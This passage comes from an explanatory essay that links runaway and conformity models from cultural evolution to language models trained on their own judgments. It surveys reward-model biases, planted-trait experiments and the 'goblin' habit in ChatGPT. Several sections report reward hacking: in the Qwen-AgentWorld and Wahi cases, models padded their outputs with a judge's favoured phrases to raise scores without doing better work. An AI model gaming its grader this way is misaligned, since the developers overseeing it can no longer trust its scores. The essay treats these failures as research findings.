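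Nakahashi concludes that irrational preferences, which bring neither good genes nor direct benefit, are more likely to evolve when the trait or the preference is cultural. Genetic inheritance moves the next generation only part of the way from the old average towards the successful parents, but people who copy can aim past anyone they have seen. He suggests foot binding and neck rings as possible cases. He argues that strong aversion is plausible because people tend to give bad examples more weight than good ones. But he has no measurements of b, and his equations assume that individuals differ little in popularity. The equations show when a runaway can start, but not how far it would go.

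Nakahashi's choosers can't see preferences, so they never copy them. They infer their next ideal only from the traits and partners they see. Preference training also pushes a model away from failures, the rejected answers, but it applies this push to the model's writing. In Nakahashi's model, a strong enough overshoot in the choosers' ideal always unsettles the population. The corresponding overshoot in a self-judging model would be in its grading.

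### Fashions that rise and fall

A preference that people copy directly need not escalate. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* (Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2012) starts with a model of one trait, such as wearing a purple coat, and a preference for that trait. A person can have the trait, the preference, both or neither. People meet in random pairs, and one may copy the other's trait, preference or both. Someone who likes the coat is more likely to copy a person who wears one. Someone who wears the coat without liking it is more likely to give it up after meeting a person who neither wears nor likes it.

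If enough people like the coat at the start, it spreads for a while and then disappears. The number of people who like it never increases. People who like the coat copy its wearers more often, and when they copy a wearer who doesn't care for it, they may stop liking it too. Indifferent people copy less, so they tend to stay indifferent and pass their indifference on. Once most of the people who liked the coat have stopped liking it, few people take it up, and its wearers gradually drop it. The number of people who wear it at the start doesn't affect whether it catches on, so handing out coats would not create a lasting fashion.

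This model can't explain how people come to like a coat in the first place. Acerbi and colleagues therefore simulated many traits at once, with preferences between −1 and 1. A preference spread if the most-copied people happened to have it. Among the most influential tenth of people, the average early preference was 0.08 for traits that later caught on and 0.02 for traits that didn't. Preferences rose and fell about a fifth of a trait's lifetime before the trait did.

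Acerbi and colleagues compared their simulation of copied preferences with American first names and with registrations of 154 dog breeds between 1926 and 2005. In both the data and the simulation, traits that became popular quickly also went out of fashion quickly. Two rival models each missed part of the pattern. A model in which people copied at random produced a realistic mix of rare and common traits, but no link between how fast a trait rose and how fast it fell. A model in which people copied those of higher status, who dropped a trait once it became common, produced the link, but no trait had lasting popularity like that of the name Mary. These are broad patterns, and Acerbi and colleagues acknowledge that a more elaborate status model might match them too.

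In the purple coat example, the preference falls while the trait spreads, so the coupling is negative and damps the process, much as a negative ψ did in Bailey and Moore's model.

### Conformist transmission

A trait can also take over a population even if no one prefers it. In *conformist transmission*, people copy the most common variant at a rate higher than its share of the population. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* (2019) gives the example of a group in which 70 per cent make the same choice. A learner who copies one person at random has a 70 per cent chance of making that choice too, but a conformist learner has a higher chance.

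*Model 5*, another chapter of the online tutorial, derives the formula that Boyd and Richerson introduced. Each learner looks at three people chosen at random, each of whom does either A or B. If all three do A, the learner does A. If two of them do A, an unbiased learner does A with probability 2/3, and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one does A, the conformist's probability is 1/3 − D/3. D measures the strength of conformity, from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (always follow the majority). If *p* is the share of people who do A, weighting each case by how often it comes up gives the share in the next generation:

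p′ = p + D p (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor (2p − 1) is positive when A is in the majority and negative when A is in the minority, so it sets the direction of change. The product p(1 − p) becomes zero once everyone does the same thing.

If 60 per cent do A and D = 0.3, the share doing A rises by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.0144 in the first generation, to 61.4 per cent.

| Generation | Share doing A | Gain since the previous generation (percentage points) |
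|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | – |
| 1 | 61.4% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 63.1% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 64.9% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 69.2% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 82.8% | 2.9 |
| 15 | 94.4% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 98.9% | 0.5 |

The gains get larger for the first ten generations, which an observer could mistake for a runaway. Growth then slows, and the population ends in lock-in, with everyone doing what 60 per cent did at the start.

The starting shares determine which variant wins. If A had started at 40 per cent, it would have disappeared at the same speed. At exactly 50 per cent, the formula predicts no change, but in a real population chance would move the share one way or the other. *Model 5* simulates this with groups of 1,000 people and D = 1. In some runs everyone ends up doing A and in others everyone does B, while the average over all runs stays near 50 per cent. Unbiased copying gives much the same average, but its individual runs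 look very different. Testing for lock-in therefore requires looking at each run separately.

With more than two variants, one can take over without starting in the majority. *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (2022) shows that when learners look at three people, only the variant that was most common at the start survives, or several if they were tied. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024) uses a different formula, in which a learner adopts variant A with probability pᶠ / (pᶠ + (1 − p)ᶠ), where p is A's frequency. Copying is unbiased when f = 1, but even weak conformity, such as f = 1.1, eventually leaves only the most common variant. Sampling a language model at a low temperature makes its most likely words even more likely by the same kind of formula, which is one possible route to lock-in for generative models.

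Conformity also protects a majority trait from new variants. A rare variant loses a fraction D of its share each generation. With D = 0.3, a new behaviour that starts with 1 per cent of people falls to 0.7 per cent in the next generation and 0.5 per cent in the one after. Even if people were 20 per cent more likely to copy the behaviour on its merits, it would still shrink, because 1.2 × 0.7 is only 0.84. A runaway needs more extreme variants to spread, but a tail longer than any before it, or an answer with more jokes than any before it, starts out rare, and conformity would remove it.

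### Do people conform in this strict sense?

The protection against newcomers raises a question about how conformity could have evolved. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, discuss John Tooby's objection that conformity strong enough to keep groups different should also stop useful new behaviour from spreading when the environment changes.

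Henrich and Boyd tested this with 152 simulations. Several groups lived in environments that could switch between two states, each favouring a different behaviour. People copied the previous generation, tried to learn for themselves, sometimes moved to another group, and were more likely to survive if they had the right behaviour. The strength of conformity was inherited and could evolve. As long as there was some migration, it rose almost to its maximum under a wide range of conditions, and it collapsed only when the environment switched in more than about 40 per cent of generations. Tooby's objection is probably weaker in this model because some people in every generation find the better behaviour for themselves. A later paper, *Strong conformity requires a greater proportion of asocial learning*, is less favourable to conformity. In its model, strong conformists also do worse than people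 who copy according to success.

The best-known evidence for conformity doesn't test the strict version. In Solomon Asch's experiments, actors unanimously gave a wrong answer to an easy question about the length of a line before the real participants answered. *The power of social influence* (2023) reports that participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8 per cent of these trials, and that the average in 44 close replications was 25 per cent. The actors clearly influenced the participants, but the strict version requires people to follow a majority more often than its share of the group, which is impossible when that share is 100 per cent.

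Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012), in *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, ran a more direct test at Edinburgh Zoo. Visitors could answer questions on cards, by writing or drawing, beneath a display of 16 earlier cards. The researchers varied the share of written cards on display from 0 to 100 per cent and collected 1,105 new ones, of which they analysed 738 after discarding scribbles and other poor answers. The share of written answers rose with the share on display, from 38 per cent when none of the displayed cards were written to 69 per cent when half were. The relationship was close to a straight line, and any curve was the opposite of what strict conformity predicts, which is a response that is steepest around the middle.

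Visitors also had a slight preference for writing. Claidière and colleagues worked out that if each session's answers became the next session's display, starting from drawings only, the share of writing would rise to roughly 80 per cent. A small, fixed preference combined with ordinary copying can therefore lead most of a population to adopt one variant, though in this case not all of it.

Other experiments do find strict conformity. According to the 2024 review, participants in group experiments copy the most common trait disproportionately, though not all do, and they do so less than would maximise their payoffs. They conform mainly after joining a new group whose members already know the local conditions. They conform less when the environment has changed for everyone, the situation that worried Tooby.

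Researchers also disagree about how to recognise conformity from behaviour. Conformists produce an S-shaped curve when their choices are plotted against the share of people who already do A. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* (2016) shows that the same shape can appear when people copy only a fixed subset of the population, or when they like one variant less. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* (2018) defends the curve as an indicator. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, shows that groups can converge without copying. In her simulations, animals adjusted their own behaviour by trial and error, and members of a group ended up behaving alike in about 95 per cent of cases because they faced the same pressures from food and predators. Uniform behaviour is therefore weak evidence of conformity, in animals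 or in a model's answers.

### Preference and frequency

*Formalising prestige bias* (2024) illustrates a preference for a trait with a learner who tends to choose larger tennis rackets, no matter who owns them. A conformist chooses the most common racket, whatever its size. Runaway needs a separate preference for the trait itself, whereas conformity depends only on how common each variant is.

The two learners behave alike while large rackets are common, but when someone brings a racket larger than any before it, the learner who likes large rackets wants it and the conformist ignores it. A self-judging model could be tested the same way, by having it grade an answer with more jokes than any it has written. A judge that prefers jokes would score that answer above its usual ones, while a judge that favours only typical answers would score it below them, even if both had raised the joke rate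 equally until then.

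## How a judge comes to reward an arbitrary trait

Fisher argued that long tails once came with a small survival advantage, so hens gained by choosing males that had them. A model acting as judge may favour a trait, such as joking, from the start because of the text and human choices it learned from. Or it may have no preference for the trait but still reward it because the answers that have it also happen to be better.

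### Biases in existing judges

Yuan and colleagues prompted a language model to act as the judge. Many developers instead use a *reward model*, a program trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score any answer. Researchers have measured biases in both kinds of judge, most often a length bias.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, because a correct solution stays correct when padded. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 180 words, a correct one of about 170, and a padded version of the correct one of about 480. A reward model that scored only correctness would pick the correct answer equally often whether or not it was padded, but all five showed some length bias. The oldest did no better than chance when the answers had ordinary lengths, yet it chose the padded correct answers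 at a high rate. Several newer models favored shorter answers, and could score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for longer answers, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect.

Language models that act as judges differ in their length preferences too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with expanded versions. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama favoured the longer version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no bias. Claude slightly favoured the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much less bias, with all 21 of its judges below 0.011, but it used a single set of grading instructions and one way of varying length, and warns against generalising. The two studies measured bias differently, so their figures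 aren't directly comparable. If judges do differ in direction, the same self-judging procedure could make one model wordier and another terser.

Reward models also respond to arbitrary traits other than length. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 per cent on average. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the models could otherwise judge correctly, they favoured that answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models on answers altered to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as flattery or vagueness. The models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters in 39.4 per cent of comparisons.

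Human preference data can teach such biases. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a set of human preferences used to test reward models, for surface features that predict the preferred answer. In the safety questions, every answer with a certain kind of apologetic refusal was preferred. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, but because the apology comes with the refusal, a reward model trained on data like this has little evidence of which one earned the preference. In the mathematics questions a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer, and in the factual questions headings did. *UNMASK* analysed the data but did not train a model on it.

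Removing one bias may also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several superficial features that each carry some information about quality. If a developer corrects only for length, training may push the model towards another of these features, such as confident wording.

### How much a small bias matters

Selection depends on how a judge ranks several answers to the same prompt, which *agreement* measures. Comparing answers to different prompts can misrepresent this ranking, partly because some questions need longer answers than others. Across a mix of prompts, the scores of the oldest reward model in Fein and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.61 with answer length. In a different test, which compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the average absolute correlation across the five models was only 0.10.

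A correlation of 0.10 between score and length produces steady selection for longer answers. Suppose scores and lengths both follow bell curves, and the judge ranks four answers, as in the procedure of Yuan and colleagues. The top score will be about one standard deviation above average and the bottom score about one below. The preferred answer will then be about 0.2 standard deviations longer than the rejected one, and it will be the longer of the two in about 56 per cent of pairs. This difference is too small to notice in a few pairs, but training combines thousands of them.

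Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied a similarly slight preference for certain words. They compared two versions of a small Llama model, one from before training on human feedback and one from after. Each version continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for the earlier one. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million, though the starting figure is based on only one or two occurrences.

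They then tested whether people like such words. They paired abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They recruited raters from countries where AI companies often hire people for this work. In 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4 per cent of the time.

This preference is about as modest as the advantage Fisher imagined, but the experiment does not show that it caused the increase. The two Llama versions also differ in other parts of their training. In pairs where one abstract contained "nuanced", the word that increased most, raters chose the version with more favoured words only 46.6 per cent of the time. The word may have put them off, and Juzek and Ward suggest that it stood out too much. If the preference did cause the increase, it could have done so without growing stronger, just as the fixed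 judge's bonus for jokes stayed the same.

### Biases that training discovers

A judge sometimes favours a trait that few answers have until training makes it common. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to predict how a computer would respond to a command. A language model acted as judge, scoring each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The model in training began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judging prompt. Both habits raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team responded by basing a tenth of the reward on mechanical checks, having the judge mark predictable content by exact match, and hiding the model's reasoning from the judge.

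Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a similar case in systems that review contracts and code. One model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the changes that improved its results, some of which depended on a language model's verdict. The new instructions made the reviewing model fill its explanations with the judge's preferred words. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model became no more precise at finding defects. The size of the jump is uncertain because the test sets had between 9 and 100 cases and the figures come from single runs.

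Wahi argues that optimization pushes a model towards a judge's errors instead of averaging them out. Better judging instructions may not prevent this. When Wahi tried to make a judge of code quality less lenient, four successive rewrites of its grading criteria failed to raise its rate of exact agreement with reference scores above the original 46.3 per cent. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the rate to 51.9 per cent. Another model had produced most of the reference scores, so these rates only partly measure agreement with people.

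### A useless word that came with good answers

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a case in which the original judge had no preference for the trait, the word "AI".

1. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on two kinds of answer. One kind was accurate and safe and mentioned "AI" in almost every sentence. The other never mentioned it and told users to do harmful things. When a request contained the phrase "can you", the trained model used the word in 42.4 per cent of its answers, compared with 11.8 per cent otherwise.
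2. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 requests. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair.
3. Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on these pairs. They used it to train the original model by reinforcement learning, and separately to pick the best of up to 16 answers, which changes no weights. They also trained the original model directly on the pairs, as Yuan and colleagues did.

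The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19 to 100 per cent under both training methods. When the reward model picked the best of 16 answers, the share rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

GPT-4.1 did not cause this by favouring the word "AI". When it compared answers with similar content, it preferred the one without the word in 79.4 per cent of cases. But in 41 per cent of the training pairs only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.12 per cent only the rejected one did. When people picked the best and worst answers for about 1,000 requests, the imbalance was similar, at 36 per cent against 1.3 per cent.

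The reward model trained on those pairs scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9 per cent of new pairs with similar content. GPT-4.1 had ranked the answers by quality, but the pairs recorded only which answer won, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well. A similar change would occur if hens at first chose healthy males and their descendants came to like long tails for their own sake.

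### Selection by judges that disliked the word

Hahm and colleagues then replaced their reward model with four from other developers, none trained on the biased pairs. When two versions had similar content, these models scored the one with "AI" higher in only 13 to 30 per cent of cases. Yet when each was used to pick the best of several answers from the altered model, the share with "AI" still rose.

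The scores from one of them, Skywork-Reward, show why. With similar content, the version with "AI" scored about 4.5 points lower on average. But among the altered model's real answers, those with "AI" scored about 31 points higher, because the others were so bad. The judge's penalty for the word was far too small to outweigh the difference in quality. In the terms of the joke example, the judge's preference for the trait was negative, but its agreement with the trait among the candidates was positive. Because selection follows agreement, a developer who tests a judge only on matched pairs could conclude that the judge is safe and still see the trait spread.

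In a version of the experiment without the "can you" condition, 45.4 per cent of answers contained "AI" whatever the request. If an answer with the word always beat one without it, the better of two answers would lack it only when both did, which happens with probability 0.546 × 0.546, or about 30 per cent. Picking the better of two could therefore raise the share to at most about 70 per cent. The table compares this upper limit with the measured shares, for which Hahm and colleagues again used a reward model trained on the biased pairs.

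| Answers to choose from | Measured share with "AI" | Share if answers with "AI" always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

The word spread only when answers containing it were better than the others, but a small advantage was enough. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with "AI" slightly better, picking the best of 16 raised the share of answers with "AI" from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent. When both kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise.

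A reward model's bias towards the word "AI" could also spread to models in which the word was not linked to quality. Hahm and colleagues used the biased pairs to train reward models for two ordinary models, then trained those two models with reinforcement learning. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 per cent in the other. These increases were much smaller than in the altered model, where quality and the reward model's bias both favoured the word.

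### What happened when the reward model changed too

Hahm and colleagues also repeated the whole process five times. In each iteration after the first, they added new pairs from the best model so far to the old ones and trained a new reward model. They then trained the original altered model again from its starting point. The share of answers with "AI" rose quickly in the first three iterations, more slowly in the fourth, and far less in the fifth.

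By then both answers contained the word in 65 per cent of the pairs, up from 3 per cent at the start. In another 17 per cent, only the preferred answer contained it, down from 41 per cent. Selection had reduced the variation between answers, so the data gave a new reward model less evidence for favouring the word, which is the reverse of a runaway. However, the measure was only the share of answers that contained "AI" at all, and that share can't exceed 100 per cent. Answers that all contain the word can still differ in how often they use it, so frequency of use might keep varying for longer.

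The bias was weaker, but the quality of the answers also improved more slowly in the fifth iteration. Three types of reward model designed to resist superficial features didn't solve the problem either. Under reinforcement learning, the share of answers with "AI" reached 100 per cent with one of them. The other two held it to 59 and 67 per cent at most, but with much smaller gains in quality.

The experiment's main weakness as evidence about ordinary models is that the researchers planted the link and made it extreme by pairing the word's absence with harmful advice. They leave open whether such links arise naturally in training. The refusals and apologies in RewardBench 2 suggest that weaker links exist in human preference data.

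### How the goblins spread

Nobody deliberately taught ChatGPT to favour the word "goblin". In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to include those words. The team found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

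The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked at where the creatures appeared. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful with language. This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses.

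OpenAI then used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same problems that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the creature answers higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the difference or whether the answers were otherwise alike, as they were in Hahm and colleagues' matched pairs. The reward may have favoured the creatures themselves or playful answers, which often contained creatures, and either preference would have made goblins more common.

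The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, so this alone didn't explain why the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the instructions. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so training that changes one can change the other.

Some answers generated during reinforcement learning then became examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. At this stage the habit could spread without any further reward, because a model can copy it along with the rest of the answer. OpenAI found mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples. The company also found that the model overused "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", although most of its uses of "frog" were legitimate.

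OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, to "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless they are clearly relevant.

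The case is good evidence that a useless trait can spread from one model generation to the next and outlast the feature that started it. It is less clear how much of the rise in GPT-5.5 came from recycled answers, because the reward may still have been active during part of its training.

The case is not evidence that a self-judging model runs away, because the scorer was a stray reward signal. To learn whether the signal's bias grew from one model to the next, OpenAI would have to repeat its audit for each model and compare how much the signal favored the creature answers.

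## How training on its own choices changes a model's judgment

As far as OpenAI describes it, the goblin reward was separate from the model it trained. A self-judging model grades with the weights that training has just changed, so its grading may shift along with its writing. The comparison with Fisher's process depends on whether both shift towards the same trait.

Training a model on its chosen answers could change how it grades in three ways. The training may alter grading as a side effect, because writing and grading use the same weights. The model may grade a kind of text higher once that kind has become familiar. Or it may recognise its own writing and favour it.

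### One update, two roles

Preference training includes no examples of grading, but each update still changes weights that the model uses to judge. How much its judgment changes depends on the extent to which producing a trait and scoring it highly rely on the same weights.

A toy model with three weights shows the arithmetic. Its joke rate responds to the three weights with strengths 3, 1 and 0, and the judge's bonus for jokes responds with strengths 1, 0 and 2. Only the first weight affects both. Training for more jokes moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the joke rate, say by 0.03, 0.01 and 0. The joke rate rises by 3 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.10, and the bonus rises by 1 × 0.03 = 0.03, so the coupling is 0.3. In general,

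coupling = (g_y · g_z) / (g_z · g_z)

where g_z is the list of strengths for the trait, g_y is the list for the preference, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If no weight affected both, the coupling would be zero. If the first weight had pushed the judge the other way, it would be −0.3.

This has the same form as Lande's B/G, with g_z · g_z in place of the genetic variance and g_y · g_z in place of the covariance. The comparison is an interpretation, not a finding of the papers described here, and it holds only for small updates. Choosy mating has to rebuild the genetic covariance in every generation, whereas a model passes all its weights to the next round. But choosy mating builds a covariance that favours a runaway, and shared weights might not. In a model with billions of weights, if g_y and g_z were unrelated, the terms of g_y · g_z would almost cancel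 out.

Links of this kind can have no visible effect until later training. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), an early stage of training linked two behaviours, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal and the acacia as a favourite tree. A second stage then trained only one of the two. The other never appeared after either stage alone, but after both stages it appeared in 25 to 93 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the pair of behaviours. Yuan and colleagues' preparatory stage contained both good answers and grading examples, so it could have linked writing and grading unintentionally.

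Some developers also train the judge on purpose. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method called Meta-Rewarding, in which another judge compares several of the model's own verdicts and the model trains on the better ones. The model's grading can then change even if training on its writing has no effect on how it grades.

### Subliminal learning

Training can also change a preference that never appears in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The experiment has four steps.

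1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw away any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes says cats far more often than before.

Earlier work suggested that a trait passes from teacher to student only if both started from the same weights, or at least organise their outputs in a similar way. One explanation is that a teacher's preference for cats is a small shift in its weights, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights can match those numbers by making a similar shift, which also gives it the preference for cats.

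A self-judging model writes and judges with the same weights, so it meets the condition. If the effect carries over, training on its own selected answers could give the model a preference that the answers show no sign of.

The effect may not be robust. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

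The effect also depended on the wording around the question. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent with the add-on size that worked best. Without the standard opening instruction used in training, the same model mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent. Writing and judging use different prompts, so a shift learned while writing may not appear while judging. It is more likely to appear if the developer uses the same opening instruction for both, because most of the effect depended on wording shared by training and testing.

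Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a judge can also pass a preference to a writer through scores alone. The writer produced lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the writer's starting model, made to prefer one animal, and it scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi compared the writer with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred a different animal.

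The writer moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, and two other versions failed a preliminary check. The effects were small. A mid-sized one changed the odds of one animal's name against the other's by about 7 per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

They found that, to a first approximation, how far the writer's preference moves in one step depends on the covariance between the judge's score for each list and how much more probable that list becomes when the preference shifts. Selecting for one trait therefore changes another to the extent that the two covary, as in Lande's second equation. Their judges never changed. In a self-judging model, the writer is also the next judge, so a preference the writer picked up would affect the next round of judging, and even small effects could add up over many rounds.

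### A taste for familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to every word of a text, given the words before it. *Perplexity* summarises how surprising the text is to the model on average, so low perplexity means that the model could easily have written it. If judges score low-perplexity text higher, a trait that training has made common will score better because it is common.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this with Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They had eight models judge the pairs and measured their *self-preference*, the tendency to favour their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the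 largest of the eight. Three models showed a slight bias against their own answers.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, for the six models where they could calculate it. Most of these judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. Since every model also assigned lower perplexity to its own answers on average, they conclude that self-preference is largely a preference for familiar text. They could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

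This route resembles Bailey and Moore's ψ, which describes how the males a female has met affect her preference. This comparison is also an interpretation, and it is looser than the one with genetic covariance. A hen's experience changes her preference but not her genes, whereas a model becomes familiar with its own answers through training, which changes its weights. Familiarity is therefore one way the shared weights could produce a coupling.

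A positive ψ can also help tails grow past their original range, whereas a judge that favors familiar text would mark down an answer with far more jokes than usual. Favoring familiar text should therefore lead to lock-in, much as conformist transmission does, unless the judge also has a separate preference for more jokes.

A model's preference for familiar text might grow with training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of models with seven billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through successive stages of training, though these models did not train on their own verdicts. At each stage the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured surprise in nats, a logarithmic unit, averaged over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a story.

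| Stage | Surprise of its stories to the other family's untrained model | As judge, lean towards the more predictable story (percentage points per nat) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, before training | 1.915 nats | 5.7 |
| OLMo-2, after imitating examples | 9.2% lower | 4.8 |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 7.0% lower | 6.4 |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | 6.9 |
| Zephyr, before training | 2.105 nats | −2.4 |
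| Zephyr, after imitating examples | 24.9% lower | −2.3 |
| Zephyr, after preference training (final) | 24.0% lower | −7.6 |

The writing became more predictable in both families, but the models' preference for predictable writing barely changed when they acted as judges. OLMo-2's preference rose by about one point per nat, and Zephyr's fell. With only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out a shift of about 5 percentage points on the pairs that differ most. No judge read its own family's stories, so the result doesn't show whether a model comes to like its own habits in particular.

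Even a constant preference for familiar text could reinforce a trait, because training changes which text is familiar. For a trait confined to one spot in an answer, the effect is probably tiny. In the lock-in example, closing jokes rose from 40 to 96 per cent of answers, which raises the log odds of a joke by 3.6 nats, or 0.018 nats per token over a 200-token answer. At about 6 points per nat, the rate for the untrained OLMo-2 judge, the joke would gain a tenth of a percentage point. A style that runs through every sentence could gain more. The first stage of training made Zephyr's stories about 0.5 nats per token less surprising to OLMo-2's untrained model, which would add about 3 points at the same rate.

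### Recognising one's own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then gave each model pairs containing one of its own summaries and one by a person or another model. In separate tests, the model had to pick the summary it had written and the better summary. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

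Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using 500 articles, which raised accuracy above 90 per cent. The training covered only who wrote a summary, but the models' judgments of quality changed too. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, in a nearly linear relationship. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the summary with more vowels, fell on the same line. The researchers regard this as evidence, but not full proof, that recognition causes self-preference. Whatever the cause, the experiment shows that training on one kind of question can shift a model's judgment on another.

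Later studies disagree about whether models recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave ten newer models a text and a list of the ten possible authors. The models named the right author 10 to 11 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce. For the longer texts, 97.7 per cent of their guesses went to models from the GPT and Claude families. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Davidson and colleagues with a similar result, in which models asked to find their own answer chose the one they considered best.

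Part of the disagreement may come from the task, since Bai and colleagues showed models one text at a time, whereas Panickssery and colleagues got their best results from pairs. With single summaries, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. A model may also react to its own text without being able to report that it wrote it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), models were more certain about the next word when reading their own text than when reading other models' text. The effect was almost absent in models with about two billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

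The size of the self-preference is also in dispute. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that do a task well generally judge it well too, so a strong model that prefers its own answers may often be right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They compared how often the judge still voted for that answer with how often it voted for an equally bad answer by another model. On one set of open-ended questions, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave its own bad answers 39.1 per cent of its vote, only 6.8 percentage points more than it gave other models' equally bad answers.

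Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. On average, the judges' uncertainty about hard questions accounted for 89.6 per cent of the apparent self-preference, but some bias remained in about half of the experiments.

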